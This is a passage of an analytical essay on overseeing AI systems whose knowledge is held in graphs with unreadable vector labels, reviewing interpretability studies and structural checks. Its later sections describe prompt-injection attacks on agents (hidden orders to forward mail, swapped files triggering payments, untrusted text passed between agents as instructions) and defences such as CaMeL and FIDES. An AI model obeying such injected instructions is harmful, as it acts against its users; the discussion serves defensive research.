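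The sentences in these experiments are also simple. Zhang and McCoy used the template "the *subject* will *verb* the *object*", with 77 occupations and five verbs. That allows at most 77 × 5 × 77 = 29,645 sentences, or about 15 bits of variation. Their imitations accounted for over 90% of the variance in vectors from models designed to produce embeddings, but the guaranteed figure for language models was only 60%. The rest may be noise or content that the three roles don't cover. In their number-sequence experiments, the imitations missed about 6% of the variance, yet the networks still gave the right output 99.97% of the time, so a test based on one task can miss content that matters only for another.

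Hidden structures can also be nested. In *Learning and Analyzing Vector Encoding of Symbolic Representations*, Fernandez, Çelikyılmaz and colleagues (2018) trained a network on a small formal language for trees and questions about them. The network converted each expression into a vector, then produced the answer from that vector. In one example, it unpacked four levels of nesting to do so. The network saw the question together with the tree, so the vector may sometimes have stored only the answer. But the researchers also compared expressions that contained two symbols and no question. Replacing one symbol changed the vector by nearly the same amount whatever the other symbol was, as one would expect if the vector stored the two separately.

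So in the medical system, C's label could repeat the information in its edges, add to it or contradict it. If the edge from C led to drug D but the label named a different drug, the overseer couldn't tell whether the system relied on the edge or the label.

The tensor product account, if right, would help with correction, because replacing one filler changes the vector by the same amount whatever else the label contains. An engineer who knew the right vectors could change "raises" to "lowers" in C without changing the rest of the label. But this would work equally well on the internal vectors of an ordinary language model, where McCoy and colleagues did it, so it isn't a reason to prefer a graph.

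### Visible structure with learned content

An experiment by Palangi, Smolensky and colleagues, *Question-Answering with Grammatically-Interpretable Representations* (2017), came closer to Drexler's hope that a suitable format will encourage readable parts. They took a network that answered questions about Wikipedia passages and replaced one of its six layers. For each word, the new layer chose one or more symbols from a fixed list and one or more roles from another, and bound them with a tensor product. The symbols and roles had no meaning before training.

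Many of the symbols and roles acquired a meaning. When a word strongly activated role 9, it was a determiner such as "the" or "an" 96% of the time. The network tended to assign symbol 27 to occupations, including "composer", "mathematician" and "guitarist". Palangi and colleagues could also trace a wrong answer to its cause. When asked what type of TV show *Doctor Who* is, the network answered "Time Lord". It had given the "Who" in the title the same symbol as the question word "who", so it apparently looked for a person.

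The names that people gave to the symbols were less reliable than these examples suggest, though the examples are roughly what an overseer would want from a readable graph. The list for the occupation symbol also includes "how" and "strict". The model assigned symbol 2 to "phrase", "wrong", "God" and "nickname", and Palangi and colleagues found no coherent meaning in it. They describe symbol 29 as the symbol for months, but the model assigned it to every instance of "March" and "June" and none of "May" or "September". Its closest matches were mostly years, along with "kilometre" and "slavery". Of the words assigned to role 17, 82% were verbs or adjectives, but only 4% of verbs were assigned to it, so an overseer who searched role 17 for verbs would miss nearly all of them.

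The readable choices were also only part of what the layer passed on. Choosing exactly one of 100 symbols and one of 20 roles would carry about 11 bits, but the network passed on a weighted mixture of symbol vectors bound to a weighted mixture of role vectors. Each mixture had ten numbers, so at 16 bits per number the pair could hold up to 320 bits. The other five layers had no such structure. If the commenter is right about conservation of computation, there was plenty of room for the computation that the labels don't show.

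Neural module networks make their structure even plainer. They answer a question by connecting small networks, each with an assigned job. For "How many of the dogs are black?", one module should find the dogs, another should keep the black ones and a third should count them. In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) checked whether the modules did their jobs by comparing each module's output with the expected output. They used one dataset of statements about photographs and another of questions about paragraphs. The intermediate outputs differed from the expected ones, even though such networks can answer accurately. The visible plan therefore wasn't a faithful explanation of how the network reached its answer.

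Researchers found a similar problem in concept bottleneck models, which first score concepts that people have chosen, such as the colour of a bird's wings, and then compute an answer from those scores alone. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) found that the learned concepts encode information beyond their definitions, which researchers call leakage. This happens even though such a model should satisfy both premises, since every unit has a name and the answer has no other source. For example, a person would take scores of 0.81 and 0.84 to mean the same thing, that the wings are probably black, but the final stage can use the difference to tell two species apart.

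These models are small by today's standards, and none of them is a QNR. But each had either a structure with readable names or a training incentive to develop readable units, and training still put other content into them. A vector label in Drexler's proposal has thousands of numbers and no names, so other content should leak in more easily there and be harder to notice.

### Smaller labels and their cost

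The obvious remedy is to limit how much information each label can hold. Engineers could shorten the vectors, store each number at lower precision, or make the system choose from a fixed list of symbols. If they only shortened the vectors, they would have to shorten them a lot. In the 50-node graph, the connections hold 1% of the total content even when each label is only 1,024 single bits.

A fixed list also has the advantage that the same symbol recurs. Palangi and colleagues sorted through 120,950 words to collect those that matched each symbol, which let them notice both the occupations in symbol 27 and the muddle in symbol 2. Two nodes with unrestricted vectors may never have exactly the same label, so an overseer has to decide how similar two labels must be to count as the same.

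To encourage definite choices, Palangi and colleagues added a penalty to the training objective. For a list of weights *a*, one for each symbol or role, it is

$$Q(a)=\sum_i a_i^2(1-a_i)^2+\Big(\sum_i a_i^2-1\Big)^2$$

The first part is zero when every weight is either 0 or 1, and the second is zero when the squares of the weights add up to 1, so together they favour a single choice. Nothing enforced a single choice after training, so the network could still pass on a mixture.

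The new network scored slightly lower than the original on the standard test of overlap between the network's answers and the correct ones (76.3 against 76.8), and slightly higher on the validation set (74.4 against 73.5). But the network that got these scores had 600 symbols and 100 roles, while the one that Palangi and colleagues interpreted had 100 and 20. They didn't report a score for the smaller network, so we don't know how its performance compares with the original's. The new network also has both a different layer and an added penalty, so the comparison doesn't show the effect of the penalty alone.

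One compromise is to use sparse labels, each of which may combine a few symbols from a long list. Choosing five symbols out of 1,000 takes about 43 bits. Recording how strongly each symbol applies, at 16 bits each, takes another 80. Most of the label's capacity is then in numbers that a reader is likely to skip, and the same weakness causes leakage in concept bottleneck models. Rounding the strengths to yes or no would remove those 80 bits, but it would reduce accuracy whenever the permitted symbols don't cover what the task requires.

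Subramanian and colleagues trained the intermediate steps of their module networks directly, using extra examples of what each module should produce. They also changed the design of some modules. The modules then did their assigned jobs much more faithfully, with little loss of accuracy. Training on such examples works only where people already know the right intermediate answer, such as where the dogs are in a photograph. People can't write the correct vector for a concept that has no human name.

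Engineers would also have to limit both the labels and the agents, because content that no longer fits in one can move into the other. If they shrank only the labels, the agents could hold the rest, which is the original objection. With both limits in force, the system would have to use more nodes and edges or drop some of the content. People could at least see the extra nodes, even if they couldn't tell what those nodes meant.

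Drexler would probably resist strict limits on labels, because he wants vectors that can express more than words. A label chosen from 100 symbols expresses less than a word does, so a designer might as well use words. Any label large enough to justify his proposal could also hold several claims, so overseers would need some way to read it. In another comment, Drexler suggests that capable AI systems could interpret the messages that other systems exchange, whether in words or vectors, but he adds that it "seems unwise to rely on" this.

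## What connections reveal about meaning

Since the labels hold so much of the content, an overseer who can't read them needs to recover some of it from the connections. Drexler's argument requires that people can recognise the topic of part of a graph without translating all of it, and the connections might supply that information. A network of claims about medicines could well have a different shape from a network of claims about court cases. Philosophers were debating how much one can learn from shape alone long before such graphs existed.

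### Newman's objection

Bertrand Russell held in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that people can know the structure of the physical world but not its intrinsic qualities. In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928), Max Newman compared such knowledge to what one could tell a blind man about a picture.

Newman first defined two systems as having the same structure if their members can be paired so that two members of one are related exactly when their partners in the other are. He gave the example of a group of people, some of whom know each other. A drawing with a dot for each person and a line between each pair of acquaintances has the same structure as the group, even though being joined by a line is a different relation from knowing someone.

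He then argued that we learn almost nothing from being told that some unknown relation gives the world a certain structure. Anyone can define a relation by listing the pairs it holds between, so any collection of things has every structure that its size allows. Six objects on a desk have the structure of the drug example if we call the stapler M, the mug T and so on, and list six pairs to match the six arrows. We therefore learn only how many things there are when we are told that they have this structure under some relation.

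Excluding relations that are merely lists of pairs doesn't help much. Newman considered this move and called a relation "fictitious" if its only property is that it holds between the things it holds between. Suppose four events are named *a*, *α*, *β* and *γ*, and we want a relation that joins the first to each of the others. "Denoted by letters of different alphabets" is such a relation, and it isn't fictitious. A defender could require an important relation rather than a trivial one, but people who know only where each relation holds can't tell which are important.

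Newman concluded that Russell needed direct knowledge of at least one relation. He suggested "causal proximity", roughly the relation between events next to each other in space and time. Russell wrote to Newman about the objection on 24 April 1928. Landini (2018), in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, argues that the text of the letter is missing a "not", which would change our reading of how Russell saw the challenge.

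Philosophers still disagree about how serious the objection is. *Is structure not enough?* (2003) defends Russell, arguing that the charge of triviality fails to show that structural claims are uninformative. Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, separates two readings of Russell. On the first, we know only that suitable relations exist, so we know only how many objects there are. On the second, we know one particular structure. That knowledge is "far from trivial", but we still don't know which objects are which.

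An overseer is closer to the second position. The arrows are really there in the system's store, and nobody made them up to fit a pattern. The trouble starts when the overseer tries to say what the pattern is about. The same six nodes and six arrows that described a drug trial also fit a dispute between neighbours:

| Part of the graph | Arrows in / out | Drug trial | Lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 2 / 0 | the drug | a garden wall |
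| P | 1 / 0 | blood pressure | the neighbour's cellar |
| C | 2 / 2 | "D lowers P" | "D damaged P" |
| T | 1 / 1 | a clinical trial | a surveyor's report |
| M | 0 / 2 | the manufacturer | the builder |
| R | 0 / 1 | the recommendation | the judge's ruling |
| M→T | | funds | disputes |
| M→D | | makes | built |
| T→C | | reports | reports |
| R→C | | relies on | rejects |

No two nodes have the same numbers of incoming and outgoing arrows, so no two can trade places without changing the graph. An overseer who had the drug version in words could therefore match it to the opaque graph in exactly one way. But an overseer who had only the lawsuit version would also find exactly one match, and would have no hint that anything was wrong.

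Small patterns are bound to repeat. There are only 1,043 ways to arrange six arrows among six unnamed nodes if no arrow leads back to its own node or duplicates another. A store with a million separate records of this size would average 959 records per pattern.

Newman's remedy applies fairly well here. An overseer who knows that the kind of arrow between R and C always means "relies on" can see what depends on what wherever such an arrow appears. This doesn't settle whether the graph concerns medicine or law, since a judge's ruling can also rely on a claim. But for someone tracing a bad decision, knowing the meaning of one common kind of arrow may be more useful than knowing the names of many nodes.

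### Names that nobody can lean on

AI researchers met a similar problem in the 1970s, when many of them stored knowledge in semantic networks, which were graphs labelled with English words. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) criticised several practices in his own field. One of his targets, as *Truly Part of You* recounts, was a network in which HAPPINESS had an "is a" link to STATE-OF-MIND. He advised programmers to replace suggestive names with meaningless ones and see whether they still admired the system. With STATE-OF-MIND renamed G1073, the link reads HAPPINESS is a G1073, which he thought looked "much more dubious".

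McDermott applied his advice to programs too. In a passage reproduced in *wishful mnemonics* (2023), he suggests that a researcher who names a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" call it "G0034" instead, then try to convince someone that G0034 does any part of understanding.

Every reader of a graph with opaque labels has to take McDermott's test. With a word-labelled graph, some of what people seem to understand comes from their own knowledge of English, and the system may not use the nodes as the words suggest. Opaque labels at least don't mislead readers in this way, but the risk returns when researchers name the nodes. Palangi and colleagues, for example, named a symbol "months", but their network never used it for May.

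The AI researcher William Woods wrote in *What's in a Link* (1975) that semantic networks did not yet have a "theory", and asked for an explicit account of what each type of link was meant to express. He argued that a network for human knowledge must be able to represent a proposition without asserting it, and to describe an object without assuming that it exists.

His point makes node C harder to interpret. C might be a claim the system accepts as true, a hypothesis the trial set out to test, or a line from the manufacturer's press release that the system has stored in order to check it. Labeling the node "D lowers P" wouldn't show which. An overseer needs to know whether the system accepts the claim as true, and that depends on conventions for the whole graph.

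The same problem arises in other formats. *Meaning and Links*, a later paper by Woods, applies the same ideas to table columns and record fields. The bundles in a Large Knowledge Model would presumably need the same kind of account.

Woods himself tied meaning to procedures. He argued that a system knows what "snow is white" means only if it has a stored method for deciding whether the sentence is true in a given situation. On this view, people learn what a link means partly by watching what the system does with it, although a system's behavior can be entirely correct even when its concept is wrong.

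### Right answers from wrong meanings

Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks with explicit logical rules. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) focuses on a design in which a neural network reads concepts from raw input, such as a photograph, and a rule supplied by people computes an answer from those concepts. Engineers usually train the network only on the final answers, because labelling every concept is expensive. A reasoning shortcut occurs when the answers are accurate and obey the rule, but the network has attached the wrong meanings to the concepts.

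The main example is a self-driving car that must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. A network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights still stops every time. If someone later installs the network in an ambulance, with a rule that allows crossing red lights in an emergency, the ambulance may keep driving when there are people in the road.

The smallest case uses the rule XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It happens to fit the medical system. Let *a* be 1 if a patient's blood pressure is too high and 0 if it is too low. Let *b* be 1 if a drug raises blood pressure and 0 if it lowers it. The drug suits the patient when exactly one of these is 1. Now suppose the network reads both inputs the wrong way round:

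| Patient's pressure (*a*) | Drug's effect (*b*) | Inverted reading | Suitable? | Answer from inverted reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| too low (0) | lowers (0) | 1, 1 | no (0) | no (0) |
| too low (0) | raises (1) | 1, 0 | yes (1) | yes (1) |
| too high (1) | lowers (0) | 0, 1 | yes (1) | yes (1) |
| too high (1) | raises (1) | 0, 0 | no (0) | no (0) |

The two mistakes always cancel, because

$$(1-a)\oplus(1-b)=a\oplus b$$

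and no amount of further training on the same question would reveal them. They would show up only when someone used the readings for something else. If engineers added a warning for patients with low pressure, the patients with high pressure would get it.

People named the neurosymbolic system's concepts, but the system didn't use them in line with those names. In a QNR, whose labels are opaque vectors, nobody specifies which vector should mean "lowers", so only the overseer can misname it. The overseer could swap the names of the two vectors and still find that every recommendation makes sense.

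Marconato and colleagues give a formula for the number of such shortcuts. Let *g* be the true values of the concepts, *α*(*g*) the values that the network reads, and *β* the rule. Then

$$\text{shortcuts}=\sum_{\alpha}\mathbf{1}\big\{\beta(\alpha(g))=\beta(g)\ \text{for every } g \text{ in training}\big\}-1$$

This is the number of readings that never change an answer in training, minus one for the correct reading. It covers only networks that always assign the same reading to the same input, and leaves out mixtures of such readings, which are also possible.

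With two inputs there are four combinations, so a network that reads them together has 4⁴ = 256 possible readings. XOR gives two combinations the answer 0 and two the answer 1. The network can swap or merge combinations with the same answer, so each of the four has two acceptable readings. That makes 2⁴ = 16 readings, of which 15 are shortcuts. If the network must read each input separately, only the fully inverted reading remains. The same method gives the counts for other rules:

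| Rule | Shortcuts if the inputs are read together | Shortcuts if they are read separately |
|---|---|---|
| *a* XOR *b* | 15 | 1 |
| *a* OR *b* | 26 | 0 |
| *a* + *b* | 3 | 0 |
| 2*a* + *b* | 0 | 0 |

The formula also shows four ways that shortcuts can be eliminated. The rule can give every combination of concepts its own answer, as 2*a* + *b* does. The training examples can cover enough combinations to rule out every wrong reading. Engineers can change the training objective, for instance by requiring the network to reconstruct its input, which it can't do if it has merged two different inputs into one concept. They can also restrict the readings the network can learn, as with separate inputs.

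A network that fits unlimited, noiseless data perfectly must read the concepts correctly if these measures reduce the count to zero and the system can't become more confident by hedging between readings that imply different answers.

The guarantee weakens if the system gives even a few wrong answers. Marconato and colleagues report a bound for systems that apply the same reader to each of *k* inputs and combine the results with a rule whose output reveals the inputs' value whenever they all share one. Addition meets this condition, but XOR doesn't, since 0 XOR 0 and 1 XOR 1 are both 0. The bound on misread concepts shrinks with the *k*-th root of the rate of wrong answers. With two inputs, making wrong answers 100 times rarer lowers the bound only about tenfold.

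Marconato and colleagues find shortcuts in many benchmarks but say their frequency in real applications is difficult to gauge, so we can't conclude that every such system is full of them. They also consider shortcuts harmless where people want only accurate answers. The larger difficulty for a QNR is that nobody could count the shortcuts, because the formula needs a known rule and a known list of concepts, and in a QNR training produces both.

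### What a few anchors can settle

The natural remedy is an anchor, a meaning the overseer knows independently. In the XOR example with separate inputs, an overseer who knows which reading means "high pressure" has only one consistent way to name the rest. But if the network processes the inputs together, anchoring one combination only halves the 16 possible interpretations, so the overseer must anchor all four combinations to be sure. An anchor helps people interpret other nodes only if labels keep the same meaning from place to place.

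When they do, fixing one meaning can fix several others. Marconato and colleagues illustrate this with a network that learns to read handwritten digits from their sums. Suppose its only training examples are pictures of 4 and 5 with the sum 9, and pictures of 3 and 2 with the sum 5. It could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. Now add two examples, 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8. The first forces the network to read 5 correctly. Then 4 + 5 = 9 fixes 4, 5 + 3 = 8 fixes 3, and 3 + 2 = 5 fixes 2.

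The same could happen in a large graph if the overseer also had a word-labelled graph covering some of the same subject matter, such as a public database of drugs. The overseer could start from a few nodes known in both graphs, called anchors, and look for other nodes with matching connections. Each unknown node has one of four relationships to each anchor: no arrow, an arrow in, an arrow out, or both. Ten anchors therefore allow 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, enough in principle to tell a million nodes apart.

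Real graphs are too sparse for that. If the edges in the earlier example of 50 nodes and 80 edges were placed at random, about half of the remaining 40 nodes would have no direct connection to any of the ten anchors. The overseer would have to identify the nearer nodes first and use them as anchors for the rest, so mistakes would spread. If each identification were 95% reliable, all five in a chain would be correct only about 77% of the time.

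A node is much easier to pick out in an irregular graph than in a regular grid, where most nodes look alike. A store of real knowledge would probably contain some nodes with thousands of connections and many with only two or three, so a common drug or a large manufacturer might stand out at once.

Telephone records can similarly reveal who uses a number, even without recordings of the calls. Suppose an investigator has a year of records and knows that a few of the numbers belong to a heart clinic, a pharmacy and a company that sells heart monitors. A private number that contacts all three in one week probably belongs to a heart patient or someone looking after one. A number that receives 200 short calls a day is probably an office. If the investigator also has somebody's address book, the pattern of contacts may be enough to find that person in the records.

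The investigator still wouldn't know whether the clinic had good news, what dose the doctor prescribed, or whether the patient agreed to an operation. The guess about the heart patient could also be wrong, since a journalist writing about heart monitors might call the same three numbers.

Engineers could use logs of messages between AI agents to make guesses of this kind. If one agent always receives vectors just before another orders a medicine, and the ordering agent's job is known, an engineer can guess what the first agent contributes. The role of an agent with an entirely new job would be harder to guess, because the engineer would have no known pattern to compare it with.

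### Distance as evidence

A graph with vector labels also has an arrangement of vectors, which Newman's bare structures and telephone records lack. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (Cowley, Lau et al., 2026) tests whether that arrangement reflects how different subjects are related.

They began with temperature. Their concepts were 18 water words, such as "ice", "steam" and "boiling water", and temperatures in degrees. For each concept, they averaged a language model's internal vectors over texts that expressed it and subtracted the average over texts that didn't. The texts for the water words contained no numerical temperatures, and the texts for the numerical temperatures contained no water words.

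Cowley and colleagues then measured moves, where a move is the difference between two vectors in the same group. For example, the move from icy water to boiling water corresponds to the move from 1°C to 100°C. They calculated the cosine distance between every pair of the 49 moves among the water words, did the same for the corresponding temperature moves, and checked whether the two sets of distances came in a similar order.

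The orders agreed fairly well. In the model Gemma 2 2B, the rank correlation was 0.62, where 1 would mean identical orders. When the researchers shuffled which water words went with which temperatures, the correlation averaged 0.31. This average was above zero because two moves that share an end point tend to be similar under any pairing. The probability that a shuffled pairing would match the real score was at most 0.0002.

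The water words and the numbers had similar internal patterns in different parts of the space, which is close to Newman's definition of two systems with the same structure. A shared "hotter" direction doesn't explain the similarity, because corresponding moves in the two groups pointed in almost unrelated directions, with an average cosine of 0.07.

The method gave similar results for three metaphors, including argument as war, where "attack" corresponds to "criticise" and "surrender" to "concede". The temperature and metaphor results also held in two larger models. The method did worse on professions. Doctor, patient and clinic should correspond to lawyer, client and law firm, but only two of the ten pairs of professions showed clear agreement. Cowley and colleagues suspect that the professions were too similar for the method to isolate the pattern.

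This is evidence that vectors carry information about meaning beyond the arrows, but an overseer couldn't use it to interpret an unknown graph. The researchers chose the pairing of water words with temperatures before testing it. There are about 6.4 × 10¹⁵ ways to pair 18 unknown labels with 18 words. Even if only one wrong pairing in 5,000 scored as well as the right one, more than a trillion wrong pairings would do so. The method is better suited to checking an existing guess. Methods that align two vector spaces without known pairs have to search for the right pairing as well.

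Cowley and colleagues also caution that they haven't shown that the model uses these relationships. A pattern in the vectors could be a side effect of training and never affect the model's answers.

### What stays hidden

An overseer with some anchors can therefore expect to learn a region's topic and the role of many of its nodes, and to recognise things that also appear in a graph people can read. Drexler's premise about topics holds to that extent, but it is much weaker for parts of the graph far from any anchor, where the same pattern of connections might fit unrelated topics, such as a drug trial and a damp cellar.

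The most dangerous gap in what connections reveal is polarity, or whether a claim is that something "raises" or "lowers" something else. In the six-node graph, C could still be either kind of claim even if every other node and every arrow were named. An overseer who infers "lowers" because the system recommends the drug for high blood pressure is assuming that the system has its facts right, which is what the overseer is supposed to check.

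Connections can narrow down polarity if the overseer knows which arrows link claims with opposite polarity. Suppose 20 claims each state that some drug raises or lowers blood pressure. If those arrows connect all 20 claims, they divide the claims into two groups. Only two of the 2²⁰ ways to assign "raises" and "lowers" remain, and each is the reverse of the other. This is the same ambiguity as in the inverted XOR reading, and a trusted translation of any one claim would resolve it for all 20.

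Quantities are harder, because a dose has many possible values. The arrows around a node for 5 milligrams could be identical to those around one for 50. If the vectors for doses lay along a smooth curve, an overseer might put them in order, but if they were evenly spaced, their positions wouldn't show which end was the highest dose. The overseer would need at least two known doses to work out a scale. Numbers can be hard to pin down even when researchers know what they are looking for. When Cowley and colleagues tried to make Gemma produce a chosen temperature by adding its vector, only 40% of the Celsius vectors scored above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 2.

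Intent rarely produces a distinctive pattern either. A manufacturer may fund a trial to find out whether its drug works or to get a result it can advertise, and the graph would show the same arrow for both. Seeing more of the graph might help. If the manufacturer had funded ten trials and only the favourable ones had arrows leading to a claim, an overseer could find that suspicious, though an honest system might have left out the others because they had not finished.

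Connections help least with anything new, because matching against a known graph can only return things already in it. An overseer might see that an unfamiliar node connects to blood pressure and three trials, and reasonably suppose that it is some kind of treatment, without learning what the treatment is. If the system has formed a concept that people lack, there may be nothing to match. This difficulty is part of what alignment researchers call ontology identification.

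## Checks that work without reading the labels

A structural check is a test on a graph that doesn't require translating its labels. An overseer who can't tell whether a label means "raises" or "lowers" can still use one to test the graph's connections. Drexler's argument requires structural checks to help with at least one oversight task, and several do. But they all need some information from outside the graph, and some need a lot.

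### Tracing a conclusion to its sources

In the drug example, an investigator who wants to know what R rests on needs to follow "relies on" arrows forwards and "reports" arrows backwards, and ignore the arrows to a claim's subject and object. Following every arrow forwards from R would miss the trial. The arrow out of R leads to C, and the arrows out of C lead to the drug and to blood pressure, where the search ends. The trial's arrow points at C, because a trial reports a claim.

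The investigator needs a way to tell what kind each arrow is and which nodes are sources. Engineers could provide both by giving each arrow a plain-text type, without making any vectors readable. Drexler considers such types a natural part of a QNR.

The result is a list of everything that could have influenced R. If the system records every influence, the list includes everything that affected R, though it may also include items that made no difference. Recording every influence is difficult because a language model can read 20 passages and write one conclusion without any record of which passages it used. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of evidence tracing in AI agents, describes systems that follow information from its source, through each transformation, to the action that uses it. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) presents a benchmark for such systems with thirteen kinds of scenario.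 In the easiest kind, the agent copies text. In others, it rephrases information over several steps, uses it only to decide what to do next, or stores it in one session and uses it in another. A tracker that looked only for copied text would miss most of these.

The cautious alternative is to draw an arrow from everything the model read. This leaves nothing out, but after a few steps the graph links nearly every conclusion to nearly every source, so the trace no longer helps narrow down which sources mattered.

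An overseer can also use a trace to find conclusions that depend on a single node, which counting sources can miss. Suppose five hospitals supply blood pressure readings, one laboratory cleans up the data, and three reports based on it conclude that the drug works. A mistake at the laboratory would undermine all three reports, even though the data came from five hospitals. A program can find such a bottleneck by removing each node behind the recommendation R in turn and checking whether any route from R to an original source remains. If none does, R depends entirely on the removed node.

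This check flags many sound conclusions, such as a drug's maximum dose, which may properly come from one official document. It also misses some weak ones. If the store contains the same trial twice, as two nodes, the conclusion appears to have two sources. The error is worse if a second trial's arrow to the conclusion means "refutes" and nobody can read it, because a conclusion with one trial for it and one against then looks better supported than a conclusion with a single trial in its favour.

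### Restricting where information can go

The strongest structural checks come from computer security. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions, such as an order to forward the user's mail, in emails, web pages or documents that an AI agent reads. Information-flow control defends against this by tracking where each piece of information came from and limiting what that information can affect.

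CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, is one such defence. It builds on programmer Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to divide an agent between two language models. One model plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted material. That job goes to the other model, which has no tools. In CaMeL, the planning model first turns the user's request into a short program (Willison, 2025, *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*). An interpreter then runs the program, tracks which values derive from which others, and checks each action against a policy.

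Suppose a doctor asks an agent to summarise the latest report on the drug and email the summary to a colleague in the staff directory. The program fetches the report, summarises it, looks up the address and sends the email. The report can affect the summary but can't add a step to the program. If the program took the address from the report instead of the directory, the policy could block the email or require the doctor's approval.

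The interpreter uses only the connections between values and a tag on each value, so the rules work even if nobody understands the report. They would work just as well if the report were a bundle of vectors. That makes information-flow control the best evidence for Drexler's premise that connections can help people oversee a system.

Microsoft's FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, shows how the tags spread. Each value has one tag for whether it is trusted and another for who may read it. (The usual word for these tags is "labels", but they are unrelated to vector labels.) A value *z* made from *x* and *y* gets the stricter combination of their tags:

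$$\ell_z=\ell_x\sqcup\ell_y$$

Anything made partly from untrusted data is untrusted. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document, and Ben, Cara and Dan may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both. One policy allows an action with real consequences only if all the data that influenced it is trusted. Another allows a message only if every recipient may read its contents.

FIDES hides untrusted data in variables, which the planning model can pass to tools by name without access to their contents. This puts the planning model in much the same position as an overseer who can't read a graph's labels. Sometimes the planning model needs a fact about the contents, such as whether an email requests a meeting. A separate model can then answer yes or no, and a policy may allow that answer through because an attacker can convey little in one bit.

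Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and messaging settings. An undefended agent using GPT-4o fell for 152 attacks. With FIDES and its policies, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed far fewer tasks. Without attacks, the undefended agent completed 84% of tasks, averaged over the four settings. Adding only the policies lowered this to 42%, and FIDES raised it to 50%.

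The tags were also easier to assign than they would be in practice. Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. A hospital wouldn't have a list of future attacks, so its staff would have to judge which sources to trust, and the guarantee would depend on their judgement.

CaMeL's reported effect on task performance varies a lot between tests. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its performance as comparable to that of an undefended agent. In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. *Kairos* (2026) also reports that CaMeL completed fewer than half of the ordinary tasks. Both papers propose rival defences, and *SecureClaw* had to adapt CaMeL's code to fit the benchmark, which may have put CaMeL at a disadvantage.

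Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, compared CaMeL with and without its policies on AgentDojo's banking tasks:

| Model | Tasks completed without policies | Tasks completed with policies | Successful attacks with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 67% | 37.5% | None in the completed runs |
| MiMo-v2.5 | 71% | 37.5% | None in the completed runs |

In 97 of this test's 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed an action the plan would never include. Separating planning from reading usually defeats these attacks without any policy, so only the other 47 combinations really test the policies.

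Garby and colleagues also built their own agent, with a guarantee they proved by computer. It completed roughly twice as many tasks as CaMeL with its policies on, and attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had told the agent to make a payment according to a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Every connection was as the user intended. To stop the payment without banning all such requests, someone would have to read the file and notice that it looked suspicious. Garby and colleagues point out that a similar case got past CaMeL, and suggest that such cases mark the limit of what information-flow control can do.

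### Several agents at once

Protecting each agent separately isn't enough when agents give one another work. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) shows that one CaMeL agent can correctly handle some text as untrusted data and then include it in a request to a second agent. The record of where the text came from is lost, and the second agent treats the whole request as trusted instructions.

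The multi-CaMeL defence gives every request two channels, one for instructions and one for data. The interpreter keeps anything derived from a tool's output out of the instruction channel, and the second agent's planning model never sees the data. On its developers' benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average across five models with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0% with multi-CaMeL. However, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any defence, so these attacks may be too weak to test the newest models. Each model's result comes from 949 runs, and zero successes in that many runs is consistent with a true rate as high as 0.4%.

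Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the effect on task completion in AssetOpsBench, where one agent delegates work to four specialists. Putting CaMeL in each agent reduced task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the reductions were 13.4 and 0.85 points, so stronger models seem to work better with data hidden from them. These tests used no policies about where data may go, and the banking results suggest that adding such policies could reduce task completion considerably.

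The defences also use more computing power. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that, in tests with agents that operate a computer, a version of CaMeL added 1.88 times the undefended agent's tokens and a version of FIDES added 29.6 times. The FIDES version used so many tokens because it sent the full history back to the planning model at every step.

### Approving what you can't read

When a policy blocks an action, the system can ask a person to approve it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that a fair comparison should count these requests. Agents without information-flow control often have to ask before every consequential action. On AgentDojo with the model o3-mini, such an agent needed 48.2 approvals for the tasks it completed, while FIDES needed 18.8.

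The agent Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can read and endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. With o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of tasks without asking for help, compared with 50.1% for FIDES.

A person can read an email before endorsing it, but can judge opaque vector labels only by their source. Willison worries that people who receive constant requests will start approving everything, even when they can read the data. If they couldn't read it, they would have little reason to refuse. A hospital that adopted such a system might have a record of seemingly careful human approvals even though nobody had checked the content.

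One way to need fewer approvals is to check a plan before it runs. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, convert a CaMeL plan into a graph of possible states and test every path through it against a rule. For a hospital, the rule might be that the agent never orders a drug before checking for interactions with the patient's other drugs:

$$\mathbf{A}[\neg\,\text{order}\ \mathbf{U}\ \text{check}]$$

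This means that on all paths (**A**), no order occurs until (**U**) a check has occurred. If a path breaks the rule, the program returns that path, and the planning model can use it to repair the plan. The method treats loops as if they could repeat any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan. This method is one of the few checks that help people predict behaviour. To use it, they have to know which steps are orders and which are interaction checks, but not what either contains.

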